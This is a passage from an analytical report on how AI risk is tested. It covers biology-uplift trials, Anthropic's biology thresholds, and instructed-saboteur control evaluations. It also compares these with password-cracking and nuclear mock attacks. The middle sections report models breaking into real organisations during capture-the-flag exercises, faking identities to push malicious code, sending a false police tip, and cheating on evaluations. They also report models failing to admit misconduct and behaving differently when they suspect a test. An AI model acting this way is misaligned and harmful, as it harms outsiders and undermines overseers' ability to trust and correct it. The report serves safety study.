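| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
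| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The intervals are also wide. For the three central tasks, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. This range is so wide because only nine people finished, and a trial with so few successes can reliably detect only a very large effect.

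The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 volunteers who kept up their attendance, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, which raises the chance that one result looks significant by luck. Across all the volunteers, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

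Hong and colleagues then measured partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave these novices a modest advantage that seldom enabled them to finish.

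### What the models helped with

Volunteers got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. Cloning went worse because it required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments. The models often got these wrong, and a novice can't easily tell when a confident answer is wrong. The AI group sent its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but didn't request the correct materials any sooner.

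Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5% and make little difference to cell culture. Instead, AI seems to have helped most with cell culture and not at all with cloning. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were too high, the second by a factor of about five.

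The volunteers' own opinions about how much AI helped were no more reliable. Over the eight weeks, people in the control group grew more confident that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI came to think it helped less. This matters for other biology tests because many rely on someone's estimate of how a person would have done without the model.

### Trials on paper and teams of experts

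Most public studies with human volunteers have not included laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that earlier studies, including those at RAND and OpenAI in 2024, mainly asked people to find information or write a plan, and that the few hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Written plans are cheaper and safer to test than laboratory work, and researchers can grade many of them quickly.

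AI developers also use written exercises. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports expert red teaming and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, also covers expert red teaming, along with one uplift trial on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic scenario.

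A trial that only asks for written plans probably makes AI look more useful to novices than it is. In the laboratory trial, the models helped people most with getting started, and a written plan mostly captures that part of the work. It also doesn't test for practical failures such as contaminated cells. But a laboratory trial that very few people complete may miss help that would matter to someone with more time.

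Developers also test what AI can do for people who already have the skills. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of one such test from the system card for Anthropic's newest model, released in November 2026. Participants had 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Experts then graded their reports.

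The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report written with this or any earlier model scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the card, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

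If a working day is eight hours, the estimate of 15 days implies that the model made the work about seven times as fast. That number is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the model, and the laboratory trial shows how wrong such judgements can be. The graders also considered the resulting reports mostly unworkable, so the estimate doesn't measure how much time the model would save a team whose plan could succeed.

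The expert exercise leaves out laboratory work, but this matters less than it would with novices, because experts can often do the practical steps already. They need ideas and analysis from a model.

### How the volunteers differ from an attacker

The volunteers' prior training is a fairly good match for the threat model behind CB-1, Anthropic's lower biology threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, says CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and most of the volunteers were students in scientific fields. Their results are much weaker evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

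*Motivation* is harder to match. The volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus for staying until the end, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. Someone set on mass murder might keep going after a student would give up. But that person would also be working in secret and afraid of arrest, so stronger motivation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

The time limit probably lowered the completion rates. Volunteers had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject at home. They had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. In the eight-week trial, the median time to succeed at cell culture was 45 days in the control group and 31 in the AI group. Many volunteers therefore had only a couple of weeks left for a task they might have completed with a few months. An attacker has no such deadline, and more time could either widen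 the gap between the groups or let the control group catch up.

The rules also excluded *teamwork*. If ten people with the control group's 6.6% success rate worked independently without AI, the chance that at least one would complete the central tasks would be 1 − 0.934¹⁰, or about 49%. A real group could do better by dividing up the work and learning from each other's mistakes. Recruiting more people could therefore have a much larger effect than the AI effect the trial was designed to detect.

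The volunteers' skill at using AI varied greatly. Some hardly used the models, and about 40% never uploaded a picture to one, though a photograph of the cells might have been useful. This suggests that more skilled users could have got more out of the same models. However, volunteers who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so practice alone may not be enough.

The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. The volunteers began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end. Newer models score higher on biology tests and may make fewer of the errors that held people back in cloning. But the 2025 models already beat experts on some biology tests, and that did not carry over to novices in the laboratory. Higher scores since then are a reason to repeat the trial, because the scores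 alone can't show whether newer models would help novices more.

Some of the differences favored the volunteers over a real attacker. They had a working laboratory, materials on request and no classifiers to evade. A real novice would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention, combine the separate steps, and turn the product into a weapon, which the trial left out.

These differences affect the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes, so they may not cancel out. The trial is good evidence about what a lone student could do in eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and the limits on time and teamwork alone justify the warning.

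### Two known perpetrators

The best-known biological attackers were not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, including one who had studied virology in graduate school. It spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but it used a vaccine strain. The group did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

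The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a US Army laboratory and died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, the equipment and access to the bacteria, and a chatbot would have given him little help.

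Aum's failures fit one lesson of the laboratory trial, that knowledge and money don't guarantee practical success. They also suggest that a better model might matter most for working out why an attempt failed. A group like Aum has people who can do laboratory work and the money to try repeatedly, but may lack someone who can diagnose failures. A test with students who work alone doesn't measure that kind of help. An exercise with expert teams comes closer, although 16 hours is very short compared with Aum's several years.

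The closest modern counterpart to the letters would be an approved researcher who misuses their access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has weaker biology safeguards than the public version. Vetting these organisations should keep out most novices, but it may not identify a trusted employee with bad intentions.

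Two cases are far too few to define the typical attacker, and both predate AI models that could have helped. If AI lowers the skill needed, the new attackers will be people who would previously have failed or never tried, so past cases are a poor reason to leave novices out of the tests.

### Biological misuse on Claude

Real users have also tried to get biological help from Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted, none of it on Fable or Mythos.

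Such users differ from the trial's novices in ways unrelated to training. They chose their own goals, while the volunteers worked on assigned tasks. Many would also have faced classifiers, which were off during the trial. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, Opus 4.6 had real-time classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, while the weaker Sonnet 4 had fewer protections.

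A laboratory trial measures how often novices succeed at practical work, but not how many people would ever attempt it with harmful intent. A developer needs both numbers to estimate the risk, and the second is especially uncertain because the developer sees only the users it has detected. Its account records can show what those users wanted and how they tried to get it, but if it closes an account, nobody learns whether that person could have done the practical work.

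### The judgements that depend on these tests

Anthropic's two biology thresholds assume different attackers. CB-1 concerns individuals or small groups who have limited resources and known weapons. CB-2 concerns moderately resourced attackers, possibly with expert support, who have novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In the February report, Anthropic calls this second threat model "inherently uncertain".

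For CB-1, Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help with known weapons, and protects the public versions with classifiers. A trial in which novices failed has little effect on the decision to use these safeguards, because the company isn't claiming that novices would fail. The safeguards would still be in place if the volunteers were weaker than real attackers. Anthropic judged that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about that too.

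CB-2 is different, because Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models fall short of it. Here an unrealistic test could lead to a false reassurance. The company's confidence has also varied over 2026:

- In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons.
- In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
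- In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty".
- In November, it again concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an updated threshold for novel weapons, and by September the company described this threshold, CB-2, as functionally replacing rare expert talent. By that description, a model could make an expert team much faster and still fall below the threshold if the team still needed its expert. This may be a sensible threshold if expertise limits such projects, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the experts in the exercise resemble those an attacker could recruit.

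Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, and thinks there is only a small chance that such a modest improvement was enough to cross it. He objects to the method, in which scores rise a little with each model and Anthropic decides whether the total is now too high, without readers knowing what score would have changed the decision. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, suddenly making them more capable, and writes that he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

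His complaint about the missing cut-off is well supported, and METR made a similar one about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss. If the company set a figure beforehand, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, outsiders could see how close a model had come to it, and the company would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Whether the exercise would miss a sudden jump depends on the jump's source. If a new model were much better at judging which ideas are feasible, the experts' reports should improve, and Anthropic would probably notice before release. The exercise is much less likely to catch an improvement in how people use a model. After the release, someone might build software that checks the model's ideas and corrects its errors, and the test participants would not have had it. Hong and colleagues name such added tools as one reason their own results may not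 hold for later users. The Mythos 5.2 teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. Another company or an attacker could fix problems of that kind without changing the model Anthropic tested.

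## Models told to act as saboteurs and models that misbehaved unprompted

The volunteers in the biology trials stood in for people who might misuse a model. Developers also have to prepare for a model that causes harm unprompted, and researchers usually test defences against this by telling a model to act as a saboteur. In 2026, several models attacked real companies and people during tests without being told to, so the instructed saboteurs can be compared with real cases. Most of the models that misbehaved unprompted were recklessly pursuing a task they had been given, whereas the instructed models act out planned sabotage.

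### Why researchers assign the part

Control evaluations instruct a model to act as a saboteur because researchers have no confirmed case of a model that came to oppose its developer by itself and hid it. In April 2026, UK AISI gave four Claude models AI safety research to do and a chance to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. Anthropic's monitoring of one of the four, Mythos Preview, found rare reckless acts but no long-running strategic deception, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card.

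Models have come closer to sabotage in more artificial conditions. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe agents that altered records or hid a code change, for reasons such as protecting another model. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model from 2025 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either.

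### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The company disclosed three on July 30 and added the fourth on September 9. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where the "flag" was a piece of text hidden in a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and the usual cyber safeguards were switched off.

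| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found login details that gave it internet access | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
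| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed to find the flag and searched more widely | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident, then tried to give up, but the command failed | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

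In July Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models said they believed. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to be real.

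The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, and edited what it had last seen. With stronger signs of a real network, the share of trials in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of trials, the same as before. It abandoned that route in every trial only when the output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet.

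Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about having permission. In its answers to follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be on the company's site. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Adding a notice that prohibited access cut the share of trials in which it accessed the site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was harmless reading. Adding proof that the company was a real business made almost no difference.

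Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the four incidents, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise, but some of its evidence about honesty is less reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when it was told no operator would read them. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also suggested that it sometimes had doubts it didn't write down, though Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The company is judging its own product, and it has given METR access to investigate independently.

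### Fake identities in a British test

Mythos 5 did conceal things in a separate test at UK AISI. In late July the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

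In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind.

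The models had no instructions for or against deception. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The agents used deception to try to complete the assigned task, and none attacked the institute's own systems.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found a similar but less pronounced problem in other companies' models.

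### An escape at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the first three of its four incidents. OpenAI's models broke through a working barrier, whereas in Anthropic's incidents and the British one the route to the internet was already open.

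Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI attack. The only way to get the flag was to attack a pretend Hugging Face, and the prompt said that exploiting unrelated flaws would not count. None of eight released Claude models attacked it, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in conditions that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that models learn to cross boundaries when flawed training tasks reward cheating. This result supports that idea but does not show what happened at OpenAI.

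### Forms, fees and cheating

Most recorded misbehaviour is much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, or got round limits on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins.

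In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip for the police about seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

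Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", or working around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because nothing was blocking the model, which seems to have treated a real form as practice material.

Cheating on tests is more common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines it as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model the institute checked cheated in its cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, since the automated monitor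 may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

When UK AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and UK AISI does not conclude that the models meant to deceive. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model to report its own misconduct.

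### Recklessness and planned sabotage

In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic used "sabotage" for autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, excluding lesser faults such as hard-coding the expected test answers. Little of what models did in 2026 was sabotage in this sense. The models in the four break-ins were working to capture the flag, and they harmed outsiders because those outsiders were in the way or looked like part of the exercise.

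Experiments on the internal research model support this reading. The model began misbehaving when its target disappeared. When researchers replayed the exercise from that point and told the model it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it quit within four turns every time. A broken exercise would not give a saboteur a reason to quit.

Mythos 5 also responded when the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, but the effect faded. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time after three more turns of its own work. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A deliberate saboteur would presumably ignore the reminder, or pretend to obey and wait.

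The style of attack also differed. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action but didn't publish the malicious software until roughly its 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an email address and a phone number to open an account. Somebody planning sabotage would choose a useful moment and avoid attracting attention. The fake identities in the British incident are the closest these cases come to that kind of planning.

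These records can't rule out planned sabotage, however, because a successful saboteur's transcript would look like ordinary work, without the conspicuous trail that reckless models leave. In its final search, Anthropic covered about 481 million transcripts but looked first for signs of internet access, which a model would not need in order to quietly weaken a piece of research.

### Models that notice the test

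A second difference between tests and real use is that models often notice when someone is testing them. Developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, leading them to underestimate the danger. But suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 treated harmful actions as acceptable once it had decided that the victims weren't real.

Anthropic ran 150 simulated versions of an impossible capture-the-flag exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. In 76% of the harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the machines were real but the people were bots or actors. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, caused severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, again only when they said the situation was fake.

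The models were right this time that they were in a simulation. That makes the percentages hard to apply to real use, where the same model might refuse, or might make the same mistake Mythos 5 made on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. The incidents support this recommendation, because a model that will do harm in a simulation is safe in real use only to the extent that it can tell the two apart.

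Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. It had left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because its employees found the resulting model more usable. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But these scores also came from simulations, so they don't settle the question. Not every developer's newest model has improved, either.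 UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### Measuring how real a test looks

Asking a model whether it noticed a test is unreliable, because it may not write down its suspicions. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead compares transcripts of automated audits with transcripts of real sessions. In these audits, one AI model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer while another model responds. A third model, the judge, reads one transcript of each kind side by side and picks the one that looks more real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

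The audits were coding tasks that included a test no legitimate fix could pass, and the user had forbidden any change to the tests. Ordinary audits had a win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and software projects instead of inventing its own. The judge also described transcripts as "too clean" much less often.

The extra realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, cheated. Its behaviour could simply not have depended on whether it suspected a test. But Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the audits may still have been too recognisable, because a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested.

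Real materials helped much less when the situation was itself suspicious. In one audit, a model learned that its operators were about to shut it down, and it had a chance to stop them. The win rate was near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19.3%. This matters for sabotage tests because an easy opportunity to betray one's developer looks staged.

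Models also mistake real use for a test. The judge tended to mistake real conversations for fake ones if they contained harmful requests. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, the models said they might be in a test about 1% of the time, though this counts only suspicions that the models wrote down.

The measure has limits. Each comparison set held only 25 to 30 real transcripts, nearly all the successes were in coding, and an attempt to make chat audits more realistic failed. The judge also has an advantage over the model under test, which never sees a real session to compare with its own.

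### How good a stand-in the instructed saboteur is

One argument for telling a model to be a saboteur is that it avoids the problem of test awareness. The model has been told to play a role, so detecting the test gives it no reason to behave well. Researchers also get a sabotage attempt in every run. If they waited for spontaneous misbehaviour, most runs would contain none, and the model might stop misbehaving as soon as it detected signs of a test.

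The instructed saboteur can also serve as a worst-case attacker, because a model that plans harm from the start should waste less effort than Mythos 5 did searching for a phone number. But the result covers only less efficient models that attempt the same actions. For example, a threat model about betraying the developer may not include attacks on strangers by a model that is trying to complete an assigned task.

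Critics can also object that a model told to act as a saboteur may do it badly. Developers train their models to be honest and harmless, and Jain and colleagues found that models in an attacker's role sometimes refuse to attack. A model that wanted to deceive its developer would also have a reason to attack weakly, because weak attacks make the safeguards look strong. Nobody can directly measure how far these attacks fall short without a model that sabotages unprompted to compare them with.

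More fundamentally, developers who tell a model to do harm can't learn from that test when it would do harm unprompted. The 2026 cases arose from impossible tasks, vague limits and training that rewarded the wrong habits. They also took time, with the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had earlier reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

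Researchers can get closer to natural misbehaviour by training a model in flawed conditions and then not telling it to misbehave, as Anthropic did with the cheating version of Opus 4.8. That model's motive came from its training. But the researchers chose the training, so the model is still a simulated attacker, and its 38% rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would misbehave in the same way.

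An instructed saboteur that is skilled and tries hard is therefore better for testing whether safeguards could contain a model that plans its harm. An ordinary model given a long, frustrating task and no instruction to misbehave is better for testing recklessness. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no sign of misconduct this severe. They did not include a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting clues about whether the environment was real, but the company has since added one.

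## How password research, nuclear security and banking check their mock attackers

Researchers who tell a model to act as a saboteur have almost no real saboteurs to compare it with. Some older security fields have had more time, or better opportunities, to check their simulated attackers. Password researchers hired professionals to attack the same passwords that their own programs had attacked. American nuclear regulators specify the kind of attacker a site must be able to defeat, then stage mock assaults. European financial authorities have banks undergo mock attacks that use methods drawn from intelligence on real criminals and spies. AI developers could copy some of these practices, though the nuclear record also shows that tests can easily lose their realism.

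### Hired crackers against guessing programs

Websites usually store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. A thief who copies the database can scramble one guess after another and look for matches. The site can't limit these guesses because the thief makes them on other computers. Researchers estimate a password's strength by running a guessing program and counting the guesses it needs, so the program is a simulated attacker. For years they assumed this program guessed about as well as a real attacker.

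Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) were the first to test this assumption against professionals, in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*. They hired KoreLogic, which recovers passwords for large corporations and runs a well-known cracking contest, to attack the same passwords as four programs that researchers commonly use.

The passwords came from earlier studies, in which volunteers made them up under various rules. Those in one set, called Complex, had to have at least eight characters, include capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols, and avoid common words. Two other sets had longer passwords. The researchers avoided passwords from famous leaks because KoreLogic's analysts would already have known them. To check that the volunteers' passwords were realistic, they ran the four programs on 30,000 leaked passwords and got much the same results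 as on a comparable set from volunteers.

Criminals also use two of the programs, John the Ripper and Hashcat. Both programs take a list of words and leaked passwords and alter each entry according to rules, such as capitalising the first letter or adding two digits. The other two came from academic research and learn which patterns are most common in leaked passwords. All four started from the same 19.4 million entries. KoreLogic used its own lists and rules, which it had refined over ten years, and made more than 100 trillion guesses at each set of passwords. One of its analysts wrote special rules before the attack began and, after 10 trillion guesses, wrote more based on the passwords already cracked.

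The table shows how many of the 3,000 Complex passwords each attacker guessed. The attackers made different numbers of guesses, partly because some ran out of guesses to make.

| Attacker | Complex passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat, usual rules | About 2% |
| John the Ripper, standard rules | Under 3% |
| John the Ripper, larger set of rules | 29% |
| Hashcat, an expert's rules | 30% |
| At least one of the four programs, well configured | Over 40% |
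| KoreLogic | 44% |

A researcher who ran Hashcat with the usual rules would have concluded that 98% of these passwords were safe. John the Ripper's standard rules produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that met the Complex requirements, so most of the surviving passwords had never been seriously tested. Ur and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that relied on settings like these. Testing an AI defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks is a similar mistake.

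Even a well-configured program can miss passwords that another program guesses. One of the academic programs splits a password wherever the type of character changes, so it breaks "P@ssw0rd" into five unrelated pieces and doesn't recognise the word. It never guessed "P@ssw0rd!" in the tests, while John the Ripper needed only 801 guesses. However, the academic program did guess "12345678password", which John the Ripper never did. Among the passwords that at least one of these two programs guessed, 51% had guess counts that differed by more than a factor of ten.

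### Why several programs came close to the professionals

Ur and colleagues therefore also counted a password as guessed as soon as any of the four programs guessed it. Combining programs helps when they fail on different passwords. Two programs that each guess 30% of a set, and share two thirds of their successes, guess 40% between them. Up to about 10 trillion guesses, the professionals never did much better than the programs by this measure, and often did worse. The measure is cautious because it counts only the guesses of whichever program needed the fewest, as if the attacker knew in advance which one to run. Researchers can also add new programs to the group, such as the neural networks that *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) proposed for modelling guesses.

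The professionals gained most from adapting. In a separate trial, the researchers restricted KoreLogic's word lists, its rules, or its freedom to write new rules during the attack. Its private rules helped far more than its private word lists, and the rules its analysts wrote partway through brought another large improvement. But the professionals started slowly, and on one of the sets of long passwords, all four programs led until after 10 trillion guesses. A test that stopped earlier would have made the programs look stronger.

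KoreLogic is also a simulated attacker. Ur and colleagues reasonably consider it representative of expert crackers because of its contest and corporate work, but nobody compared it with a criminal gang.

AI researchers have made a few comparisons between automated and human attackers, and the results don't suggest that programs can reliably replace skilled people. In Scale AI's 2024 study, the combined successes of six automated attacks fell far short of the human result against two of three defences. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than people in a different test. An AI developer who wants to rely on programs would have to repeat the comparison as attacks and defences change.

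Password researchers also have some advantages that AI testers can't copy. A guess either matches or it doesn't, whereas somebody has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and both people and programs have learned to exploit that judge. The choice of guessing program also made little difference when Ur and colleagues compared whole sets of passwords after trillions of guesses. Rankings of AI defences may be less stable, since attacks by Scale AI's human testers ranked two related defences in the opposite order from automated attacks.

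### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

Private guards protect American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, issues a design basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service (2012) defines as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. It specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons, vehicles and tactics. The details are secret, but the public version describes several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider.

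GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, explains how the NRC drew up the version it adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its staff reviewed intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world. For each weapon or tactic, they considered who had used it and how often, whether it was used in a stable country or a civil war, how easily a group could buy the weapon, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and rejected a higher number because a larger group would be more likely to be discovered while preparing.

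GAO stresses that attacks worse than the design basis threat are possible, and the threat excludes attacks from the air. A 1967 rule also exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", which originally meant a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The company is responsible for defending against attacks up to the design basis threat, and the government is responsible for anything beyond it.

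The companies have an interest in where that line falls. The NRC's staff dropped certain weapons from the draft after the industry objected that defending against them was too expensive or was the government's responsibility. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use, because they considered it unreasonable to expect private guards to defend against them. They had no written criteria for deciding this. NRC officials said the staff's changes came from further study of the intelligence, but GAO concluded that the process made it look as if the industry's views had shaped the description of the threat. It recommended that the NRC set explicit criteria and have a different office collect the industry's comments.

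These decisions also determined what the tests could find. Mock attackers had to keep to the weapons, explosives and numbers in the design basis threat, so removing a weapon from that document also removed it from the exercises. The NRC later allowed a tougher attack, but only at plants that had clearly defeated the first two and volunteered.

### How a mock assault works

A 2005 law requires a mock assault at each U.S. nuclear power plant at least once every three years. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss would release radiation, and both sides carry weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets. An inspection usually includes three attacks over three days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses the targets and approves the plans, and its contractors follow the attackers.

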